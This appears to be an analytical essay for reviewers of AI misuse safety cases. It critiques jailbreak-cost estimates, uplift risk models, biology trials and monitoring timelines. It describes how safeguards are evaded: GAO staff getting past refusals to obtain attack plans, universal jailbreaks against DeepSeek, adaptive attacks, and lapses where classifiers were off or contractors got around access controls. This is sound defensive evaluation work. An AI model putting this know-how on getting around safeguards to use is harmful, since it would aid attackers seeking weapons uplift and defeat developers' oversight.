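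The correction for duplicates is questionable. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. But an attacker who draws combinations at random from a fixed pool will find the first of ten successful ones equally soon whether or not the ten are similar. Duplicates matter more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one repair. Including the correction in the attacker's cost makes the safeguards look more expensive to break than they are.

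The choice of measure can also reverse the order of the domains. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber was Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but it was the most expensive by the formula, at $206, among the four domains in which the search succeeded. Timm and colleagues tried many settings for the formula and the order of the models never changed, so a reviewer can rely on the ranking of models much more than on any of the dollar amounts.

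### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds no universal jailbreaks, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. A finite search can't justify that result, so Timm and colleagues used a statistical limit known as the rule of three instead.

Suppose a fraction r of all combinations work. The chance that a random one fails is 1 − r, and the chance that n random ones all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the largest r that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this chance to 5 percent:

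(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. After n failures and no successes, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 failures, the limit is 0.3 percent.

This limit applies only to combinations that FAR.AI's program can assemble, because the sample came from those, and not to jailbreaks made from other components. The program can assemble more than 100 million combinations, so a rate of 0.3 percent would still leave about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert-guided combinations can't be used to calculate the limit because they weren't a random sample, but their failure against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is further reason to think these models resist this kind of attack.

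The same reasoning works for hours of red-teaming if every hour is equally likely to bring success. Anthropic's 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would then imply a rate below one per 1,000 hours. The public trial that followed produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, which is consistent with that limit, although Anthropic had changed the classifiers in between. But hours worked by volunteers for a prize aren't a random sample of the hours a determined attacker would put in, and Littlewood and colleagues' doubts about treating all hours alike also apply.

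Timm and colleagues convert the 0.3 percent into dollars by setting W to 3 in the formula, which means the attacker tries at least 333 combinations on average. They report a cost of "over $14,200" for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, and say they are 95 percent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least that much.

The published figures don't support the $14,200 bound for an attacker who screens combinations first. Making all 103 attempts on each of 333 combinations takes about 34,300 attempts, so $14,200 works out to about 41 cents per attempt. But screening is meant to avoid most of those attempts. If almost no combination passes, the attacker makes 8 attempts on each, or about 2,700 in total, and the bound falls to about $1,100 at the same price. With a one-request screen, it would fall to about $140.

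The printed bound hardly changes, from $14,200 without a screen to $13,900 with a screen of one request and $14,200 with a screen of eight. The formula gives these results only if about 98 percent or more of combinations pass the screen, which can't be right for models that resisted almost everything. When FAR.AI's staff checked 200 random answers from two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful attacks after the second review.

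The bound is also the same for all four models, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per attempt. The appendix explaining the calculation doesn't give the price or pass rate behind the bound, and the correction for duplicates is undefined when there are no successes, so readers cannot reconstruct the $14,200 from the published method. The figure fits an attacker who skips the screen, and may be correct in that case. For the more economical attacker the estimate is supposed to describe, a safety case should use a figure closer to $1,100 until FAR.AI explains the difference.

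Even a correct bound would apply to the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less. If exactly 0.3 percent of combinations worked, an attacker would have about a one in four chance of finding one within 100 tries.

FAR.AI's headline finding, that the cost of breaking these models varied more than a hundredfold, comes from comparing $58 with the $14,200 bound, but the two figures are for different procedures. For attackers who don't screen, the bound is 15 to 20 times the cost of breaking Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and 2 to 7 times the cost of breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro. For attackers who do screen, the bound is $1,100, and the ratios fall to between 5 and 11 for Grok and between 2 and 4 for Gemini. These ratios are minimums, so the real gap may be far larger, but the test doesn't establish that it is. A developer would do better to report that none of 1,000 random and 500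 expert-guided combinations was universal, and to describe the pool they came from.

### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's estimates assume that the attacker already has the software for the attack. They exclude the cost of building it, which could be a serious obstacle for a novice, and the cost of any new accounts the attacker might need after a ban. The formula could therefore underestimate the cost of a real attack.

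Other omissions make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The most important is that every attack in the test was fixed in advance. A person whose request is refused will usually change something and try again, whereas FAR.AI's program moved on to the next combination. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because searching against each live model would have cost too much at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks are especially effective against the best-defended models, so the omission especially favors Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was not the hardest possible test.

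Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* suggests how much adaptation can matter. The company, which sells security products, attacked 15 models with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker kept trying. The success rate rose from about 2 to 11 percent against Claude Opus 4.5, and from about 3 to 25 percent against GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models, however, resisted the longer conversations better than the single messages. The success rate of the longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower when Cisco turned on the model's reasoning mode. A cost estimate therefore applies to a model with particular settings, and a developer who changes them needs a new estimate.

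Sharing reduces the cost further. An attacker who spends $14,200 on a universal jailbreak and passes it to 1,000 people has spent $14.20 per user. For the public assistant, the relevant cost is therefore the cost to the most capable person willing to share, which may be much lower than the cost to the novice in the threat model. Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that even failed attempts can have value, because an attacker who has ruled out many passwords can sell the list. Against the email agent, a message that costs $1,000 to develop costs 10 cents per victim if the attacker sends it to 10,000 people and the safeguard responds the same way for all of them.

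Costs measured in dollars also go out of date. In FAR.AI's formula, the total is proportional to the price of an attempt, so if the model's provider cuts its prices by 90 percent, the estimate falls by 90 percent even though the safeguards haven't changed. Estimates in hours also become outdated because they assume that people do the work. Once somebody automates a method that took an expert 7 hours, the next attacker pays for computing time instead. AISI, for example, has an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks. A safety case that relies on attack cost therefore needs an expiry date, when the developer should repeat the measurement with the cheapest tools available.

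A jailbreak may make the model's answers worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Many jailbreaks make a request long and convoluted, and a model that has to untangle it may have less capacity left for the actual problem. If the tax were large, an attacker might obtain a universal jailbreak and still get answers too poor to use.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured how much accuracy models lose under 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. They gave five Claude models multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, mainly in biology, with and without the jailbreaks. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy. The most capable, Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7 percent. With a 7.7 percent loss, a model that normally answered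 60 of 100 questions correctly would still answer about 55.

The strongest attack in the study, AISI's automated method, reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2 percent, and versions that were better at evading the classifiers degraded the answers no more than other versions did. Zhu and colleagues also tried it with 25 harmful biology requests against three Claude models and Anthropic's latest classifiers, and 92 to 100 percent of the exchanges got past the classifiers, depending on the model. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because a classifier would also let through an exchange in which the model refused to help. Still, no other jailbreak they tested evaded the classifiers so often with so little loss of capability.

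The loss persists for some kinds of work. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8 percent on the test that required the most reasoning, against 12 percent on one that mostly required recall. In a preliminary experiment with a longer, multi-step agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent on average. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect substitute for the open-ended help that someone in a laboratory would need. But the trend is clear enough that Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the jailbreak tax in safety cases, and a reviewer should accept that advice. A developer that believes jailbroken answers would be useless can measure the loss on its own model with the strongest available attack.

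FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers it obtained were accurate, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, checked the answers from its own smaller study. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two of the services produced plans for a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO judged the plans feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

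Each plan took less than 12 hours. In every case the prompts triggered safeguards such as refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts, but GAO staff got around them with common methods. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) adds that GAO assigned the services to the two scenarios at random and identifies them only by letter in its results, so the summary can't be used to rank them.

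GAO obtained plans from both Claude and ChatGPT, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested in June and July. These results are compatible because GAO tested earlier in the year, may have used older models, and had staff who could respond to each refusal. They also needed only one plan from each service, not a jailbreak that would work on three-quarters of the requests in a domain. An attacker who needs only one fairly simple plan may therefore spend far less than a universal jailbreak would cost. A biological weapon is likely to require many more answers, so a universal jailbreak is a more reasonable standard for the public assistant.

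GAO was concerned that the services could assemble existing information into a workable plan within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. An attacker who values the time saved has a reason to pay for a jailbreak even when everything in the answer is already public.

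## From attack cost to the risk of harm

How much harm to expect depends on more than the effort an attack takes. Safeguards that double the time a novice needs to get answers from the public assistant could prevent most attacks or hardly any, depending on how long novices keep trying and how much the answers help them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the effort an attack takes to estimate risk, for a hypothetical assistant that closely resembles the public assistant here.

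### The claims and the test

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, raises the expected harm from a class of dangers, such as biological attacks, by no more than a threshold T. Expected harm is an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten deaths.

Three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise this risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
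- While the safeguards are in place and staff follow the agreed procedures, that help will not push the risk above T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

The claim about keeping the risk below T needs the most evidence. The developer has to show that its tests, if anything, overstate the risk, that the risk is below T both now and a month ahead, and that the developer would correct a dangerous deployment within that month.

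The claim about novices is already hard to make for the strongest models. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Anthropic thinks that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The developer of such a model would need a second threat model for these actors and a red team with comparable resources.

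To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the route to harm, and the developer pays a red team to get the model to answer them. The red team may take the requests in any order, word them as it likes, and use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks from black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

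The developer then plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion for each tester. A tester who needs half a day for every request produces a straight line that reaches 40 answers in 20 days. Another may get nothing for ten days, then find a universal jailbreak and collect all 40 answers in an afternoon. In the example, the developer retrains its classifiers every day on newly discovered jailbreaks to stop attackers from collecting answers that quickly.

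Testers keep their accounts, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time it takes to open a new account. A separate red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods testers can't use. Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the number of requests the testers made.

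### Four equations

The combined curve provides E(r), the time an attacker spends on evasion to get r answers. The other inputs are the number of attempts per year (a), the average damage from a successful one (D), the distribution of attempt lengths f(t), and the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day to an unprotected assistant (Q). Experts also estimate two success curves. For an attempt that lasts t days, p_none(t) is the chance of success with no assistant and p_pre(t) is the chance with the unprotected one. The corresponding curve for the protected assistant, p_post(t), comes from the calculation:

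(1) U = R_post − R_none

(2) R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

(3) R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

U is the assistant's uplift, measured as the harm it adds per year. The integrals average the chance of success over attempts of every length. In equation 4, an attacker needs r/Q days to make r requests to an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) longer, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later.

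Equation 2 is corrected here. The printed version has p_pre where p_none belongs, although the surrounding text defines p_none and describes R_none as the risk that exists without the assistant. This is almost certainly a typo, but a developer who copied it would get the wrong result.

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, half lasting 60 days and half lasting 180. With the unprotected assistant, an attempt's chance of success is 1 percent after 30 days, 2 percent after 60, 3 percent after 90 and 8 percent after 180. With no AI, it is 0.5 percent after 60 days and 2 percent after 180. A novice makes two requests a day, and evading the safeguards adds half a day to each request, which doubles the time needed. A 60-day attempt with the protected assistant therefore gets only as far as a 30-day attempt with the unprotected one, and a 180-day attempt gets only as far as a 90-day one.

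| | No AI | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, 60-day attempt | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of success, 180-day attempt | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For the protected assistant, the total is 5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.03, or 0.2. Subtracting the 0.125 that would happen anyway leaves 0.075 added successes per year, against 0.375 for the unprotected assistant. The safeguards therefore remove four-fifths of the added risk. They remove this much because most of the danger comes from long attempts, whose success curve is steep. Equation 2 as printed would give 0.2 − 0.5, or −0.3, which would wrongly imply that releasing the assistant prevents three successful attacks every ten years.

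These invented figures are far too high for a real product. If each success killed at least 1,000 people, the added risk would be 750,000 times the annual threshold of one in ten million that Buhl and colleagues give as an example.

Now suppose someone posts a universal jailbreak online and it keeps working. E(r) falls to almost nothing, and under equation 4 the protected curve becomes identical to the unprotected one. Expected successes return to 5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.08, or 0.5 a year, and the added risk is five times what it was. Novices already partway through an attempt would take some time to benefit, and Clymer, Weinbaum and their co-authors simulate that delay.

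Attackers also differ, so the developer has to keep the whole distribution of the random variable E(r). Suppose the safeguards cost half the attackers no time and make the other half take three times as long. The average attacker still takes twice as long, but if success rises linearly between the points given above, the total is about 0.32 successes a year instead of 0.2. A developer who used only the average would miss more than a third of the risk.

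### Which way the assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Without such adjustments, most of the assumptions are more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it.

One assumption is that no novice succeeds in less than two weeks. This leaves out quick attacks, such as those using plans like the ones GAO staff obtained within hours.

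The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but the true number could be higher or lower. A helpful assistant may encourage people who would otherwise not have tried, while the risk of a ban or a police visit may deter others. If the unprotected assistant doubled the number of attempts to 20, expected successes would double to 1 a year. A cautious developer would use the highest plausible number of attempts for the protected assistant without also raising the no-AI figure it subtracts.

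Treating attempts as independent does not change the expected number of successes, because the attempts' probabilities add up the same way whether or not they are connected. But attackers who share jailbreaks raise one another's chances, and the model then understates the risk. It also gives little information about the chance of several attacks in the same year.

A further assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. The risk will be understated if the assistant also makes successful attacks deadlier or encourages people who would have given up, and overstated if refusals frustrate some attackers into quitting early.

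The model assumes attackers make the same requests in the same order however strong the safeguards are. Real attackers could respond to stronger safeguards by asking the assistant only for what they can't find elsewhere, or by no longer using it. If evasion quadrupled the time in the worked example, the model would give 0.1 successes a year, which is fewer than with no AI. A developer shouldn't take credit for wasting attackers' time in this way, and can avoid doing so by never letting the protected curve fall below the no-AI curve.

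The remaining assumption is that novices make a fixed number of requests per day, Q, and gain nothing from making more. Clymer and colleagues advise choosing a high Q to be cautious, which is right when estimating how many answers an attacker can collect before the daily retraining. In equation 4, however, a higher Q means more evasion for the same progress, which makes the safeguards look stronger. Raising Q from two to six in the worked example turns the doubling into a quadrupling and cuts the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1. Developers should therefore choose a low Q for this equation, unless they also raise the success curve to allow for the extra answers.

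### Harms that need only a few answers

The method depends on attackers needing many answers over weeks or months. If they needed only three answers, and each took half a day of evasion, the safeguards would delay a project of two or six months by a day and a half. Expected successes would be about 0.49 a year, barely below the figure without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that harms requiring so few answers are difficult to cover, and they leave open how to handle harms that happen too quickly for a developer to respond.

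The email agent is an extreme case, because a single message may be enough to cause harm and there is no long project to slow down. Its developer could still estimate risk by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. But the developer could learn little about that chance from the time attackers spend on evasion, because they can reuse a message that works.

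Some kinds of misuse, such as computer attacks, can take so many forms that no set of test requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, on the assumption that an attacker who can't get help with those won't get help with harder ones. The developer would need evidence for that assumption, since a classifier may block requests about one subject more reliably than requests about another.

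### Checking the experts against a laboratory trial

The red team measures only E(r). Experts estimate the rest, partly using tests of the model's capabilities. The example safety case lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence that their estimates are cautious.

Capability tests have become less useful for estimating the risk of harm. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks no longer reveal anything new about what models can do, although the harder ones still distinguish between models. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how much a novice could do with the model's answers.

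A randomized trial can measure that directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks that together modeled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial compared p_pre with p_none after about 56 days.

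Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent of the other group) and got further through almost every procedure. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

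In the worked example, the unprotected assistant makes success four times as likely, well above that range. Applying the range to the no-AI figures gives between −0.03 and 0.20 added successes a year, with a middle estimate of 0.05, compared with 0.375 in the example. The calculation is crude, because a ratio for one laboratory task may not hold for a whole attack. But even the largest published trial of its kind is consistent with anything from no added risk to more than half the amount in the example.

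The trial also provided the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. In a post published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a member of the trial team points out that the trial covers only novices doing laboratory work. Many of these novices may have been slow to learn to use the models well.

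The bigger problem for a safety case written now is that the models in the trial are more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the hardest planning step. Of the 60 people in the AI group who reached that step, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly, but the new one found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked when they last tried it. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so bad advice may have held people back as much as poor lab technique did. The paper also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that the trial's models made.

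Current models still make mistakes when planning laboratory work. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests planning for a common kind of laboratory work, the best system passed only 27 percent of the tasks that required a full protocol, but it solved 36 of the 50 when given ten attempts at each. An expert could pick a good plan out of the ten, but a novice might spend weeks on a bad one.

AI models help novices much more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices who could consult several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory ratio of 1.4 is the better guide for a claim about physical harm, although the gap may narrow as models give better practical advice. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of participants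 had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, so E(r) was probably close to zero for most novices and most of those mid-2025 models.

The no-AI curve is also in dispute. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that novices can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, and that only expert judgment takes years. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, but very few people in either group completed all three core tasks. If the paper is right, the risk without AI is higher than many people assume, and good advice could make more of a difference because poor lab technique would be less of an obstacle.

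The trial also tested the kind of expert judgment that the uplift model relies on. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records, to predict the results before they came out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent, though they were a small group.

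Overestimating success with AI is a cautious error, but overestimating success without it makes the added risk look smaller, because the developer subtracts that figure. The forecasters also disagreed widely about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range, although the range narrowed after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. If a developer's experts disagree that much, its safety case should show whether the top claim still holds under the more pessimistic estimates, because an average would hide the disagreement.

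New trials would help, but they take too long to finish before a product launch. METR reports that the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that developers released four new frontier models during that time. The post proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between, for models whose developers can still tighten the safeguards after release. Until there is a trial with current models, a reviewer shouldn't accept the 2025 result as evidence that a late-2026 model adds little risk.

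### When attackers can use another model

The four equations describe one assistant, but an attacker who gets a refusal can try another assistant. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security therefore depends on the weakest frontier models the attacker can reach. Switching services gives security staff more chances to notice the attacker, but nobody monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

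DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a model of that kind, since its Chinese developer lets anyone download it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of the model. It refused every direct harmful request, but three jailbreaks succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of requests in every domain. Each jailbreak took an attacker between 15 and 150 minutes, and the quickest had been public since the previous version of the model and worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek can't repair copies already downloaded.

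Suppose novices in the worked example can download such a model, and it is less capable than the public assistant. With its help, 1.5 percent of 60-day attempts and 5 percent of 180-day attempts succeed, for a total of 0.325 successes a year.

| What novices can use | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.125 |
| Weaker open model only | 0.325 |
| Weaker model or protected assistant, one at a time | 0.325 |
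| Weaker model and protected assistant together | 0.38 |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.5 |

If each attacker chooses only one model, they all choose the weaker open model, because the protected assistant would give them only 0.2 successes a year. The assistant's safeguards still keep the total from rising to 0.5. But once the safeguards lengthen an attempt by about 43 percent, every attacker has switched to the open model, and strengthening the safeguards further does not reduce the total.

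Attackers can also combine models, as many of Zhang and Knight's participants could. The 0.38 in the table is for novices who jailbreak the assistant only for the hardest quarter of their requests and send the rest to the open model, which answers those equally well. This cuts the time they lose to evasion by three-quarters. In this case stronger safeguards do lower the total, because they protect answers that attackers can't get elsewhere. They will no longer have this advantage once an open model can answer the hardest requests too.

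There is a good argument for counting only the risk that a developer's own model adds. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A developer controls only its own release, and if reviewers held it responsible for the whole 0.325, even an assistant that added no risk would fail. Some safeguards follow the same logic. When classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 detect cybersecurity work, the system sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a blocked user gets roughly the help that was already available.

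The argument becomes dangerous when other AI models count as conventional tools. Suppose the limit is 0.1 added successes a year, and four developers release models that each add 0.09 to what was available before. Each model passes, but the total rises by 0.36. A developer would also find it easier to justify weak safeguards when its competitors' were weak. Clymer and colleagues don't settle whether other models should count, since they describe the starting point in one place as "No AI assistant deployed" and in another as the existing risk if this particular assistant isn't deployed, which would include the effect of other models.

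A reviewer could ask for two figures. The first is what the protected assistant would add if it were the only AI available, which is 0.075 in the example and doesn't depend on what competitors do. The second is what it adds to the models attackers already have, including when used in combination with them (0.38 − 0.325 = 0.055). Applying the limit to the larger figure would stop a developer from using other companies' weak safeguards as an excuse, and would also catch an assistant that is dangerous mainly in combination. The developer should recalculate the second figure whenever the alternatives change, since a competitor may repair a hosted model, although attackers will keep any model they have already downloaded.

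No developer can lower the 0.325 by protecting its own assistant. Lowering it requires preparation by the rest of society. In the uplift model, this preparation reduces the damage from a successful attack, or the chance that any attack succeeds, regardless of which AI the attacker used.

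## Monitoring: claiming that a break will be caught in time

Even after someone posts a working universal jailbreak for the public assistant online, a novice still needs weeks or months to collect the answers and act on them. The developer can use that time to notice the jailbreak and close it. A safety case can rely on this if

time to detect + time to respond < time to harm

People who protect nuclear sites have used this condition for decades. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, says that detection and response must together take less time than the intruder's task. A fence only has to delay a thief until the guards arrive, so an alarm is useful only if the remaining barriers will delay the thief for longer than the guards take to get there.

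Planners find the last useful alarm by working backwards from the end of the theft. In a training example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the guards need 100 seconds to respond. At the end of the theft, the thief takes 30 seconds to cross the ground to the fence and 10 seconds to get over it. A sensor on that ground would give the guards at most 40 seconds, which is too little. The last sensor that leaves them more than 100 seconds is the critical detection point, and sensors beyond it can't help the guards stop the theft.

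A presentation by Sandia National Laboratories (2024) adds the rule "no assessment = no detection". A sensor only directs an operator's attention to an area, and the operator then has to decide whether there is a threat. Time to detect therefore includes the wait before someone looks at an alarm.

Guards at a nuclear site can take stolen material back from a thief, but the developer of the public assistant can't take back an answer. If a novice needs 60 answers and the developer bans the account after the 55th, the novice needs only five more from somewhere else. The developer should therefore measure time to harm up to the point when the attacker has enough answers. It can include the time until the weapon is ready only if it also reports the attacker to the police, who can still act during that time.

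### How much time a sudden break leaves

Clymer and colleagues test the timing in their example safety case with a simulation built on their uplift model. Novices begin attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards at once. The researchers run the simulation many times and record how the yearly rate of successful attacks rises. With their example inputs, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the break. The developer allows itself one month to respond, which Clymer and colleagues conclude is fast enough.

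The comparison leaves out the time the developer takes to detect the problem. The month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, which may be long after the jailbreak appears, so the developer has at most two months to notice the risk. The example case relies on a red team that keeps attacking the assistant after release and watches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. A real case would need evidence of how long such a team takes to find them.

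The three months also depend on how far the risk was below the threshold before the break. In the earlier worked example, the safeguards double the time an attempt takes. A novice who finishes a 60-day attempt 30 days after the break has worked for 30 days at half speed and 30 at full speed, which is worth 45 days with the unprotected assistant. If each success comes at the end of an attempt, and the chance of success rises steadily between the points given earlier, the risk grows like this:

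| Days since the break | Successes per year added by the assistant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 |
| 30 | 0.142 |
| 60 | 0.208 |
| 90 | 0.25 |
| 180 | 0.375 |

A developer that only just meets its limit has very little time to respond. With a limit of 0.25 added successes a year, a developer has three months, as in the published simulation. With a limit of 0.1, it has 11 days, so a one-month response is far too slow.

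Clymer and colleagues list three assumptions behind the simulation. One is that a broken assistant behaves like an unprotected one. This assumption is cautious because some jailbreaks make the answers worse.

They also assume that a novice's progress after the break depends only on the assistant and on the novice's current chance of success. This could be too optimistic, because someone who has finished all the easy steps and saved up the questions the assistant refused might need only an afternoon with the jailbreak.

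The remaining assumption is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. If news of the jailbreak doubled the number of attempts in the worked example, the new attempts would start to finish after 60 days and would add another 0.1 successes a year. The total would then pass 0.25 one month earlier than in the table.

If the developer can't repair the safeguards in time, it can restrict access to the assistant. This is a realistic last resort, since Claude Fable 5 went off the market after a jailbreak in June 2026. The developer can therefore promise a response faster than a repair in its safety case, if it has decided in advance who may order the withdrawal and on what evidence.

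### Evidence for the working parts

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that blocks harmful exchanges as they happen, checks identities, bans accounts, pays for reported jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours. Each measure shortens a different part of the timeline.

Live blocking has the shortest response time, because the classifier withholds the answer. But a successful jailbreak gets past the classifier, which may not flag it at all. The classifier helps detection mainly by recording the attacker's earlier failures. In the GAO's covert tests, every attempt triggered some safeguard before the staff got their plan, so the services had warnings to act on. An attacker who downloads a finished jailbreak may not leave such a record.

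*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a shadow deployment in which Anthropic's newest classifiers judged real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting it. Over a month, they would have refused 0.05 percent of queries. This is better evidence about false alarms than any laboratory test, but it can't show how many dangerous queries the classifiers missed, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained. A reviewer has to rely on red-teaming for evidence about missed queries.

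Later review can find what live blocking missed, if the records exist and someone looks at them soon enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case in which the review came very late. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers.

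Anthropic then had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search all 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search shows that a developer can review a huge archive, but by then the oldest conversations had gone unreviewed for at least 11 months. Anthropic's earlier risk report hadn't covered these platforms, so a reviewer should ask what share of all traffic is monitored before asking how well the monitoring works.

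The same article describes a second incident, in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. A safety case that quoted only the 90 minutes would be accurate but very misleading, because it would omit how long the route was open and that Anthropic needed a tip to find it.

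Published accounts of misuse have a similar weakness. Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the Associated Press (2026) reports that the company says it blocked all the malicious activity it identified. Such cases show that later review finds some attackers, but not what fraction it finds. A safety case would need that fraction, as well as the time between each attacker's first harmful request and the block.

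Published figures on bans mostly concern fairness. In the second half of 2025, users banned by Anthropic filed 52,000 appeals, and the company reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 percent of the number of appeals. A reviewer of a safety case needs to know how many answers a user typically got before the ban and how soon the same person could return. Clymer and colleagues' separate test of the identity checks would measure how soon they could return.

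A bounty can reveal a jailbreak before it appears in any user's conversations. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer also buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. This is sensible, but the seller can keep a copy of the jailbreak and sell it again, so the purchase gives the developer an early warning and the developer still has to fix the weakness it exploits.

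A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could collect every answer on the list in one sitting, but Clymer and colleagues expect a real novice to benefit from only about three answers a day. To test the daily retraining fairly, they therefore have the developer patch jailbreaks after every three successes or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. When jailbreaks are rare, the developer can also give several variations of one to different testers to get more evidence about whether a patch works.

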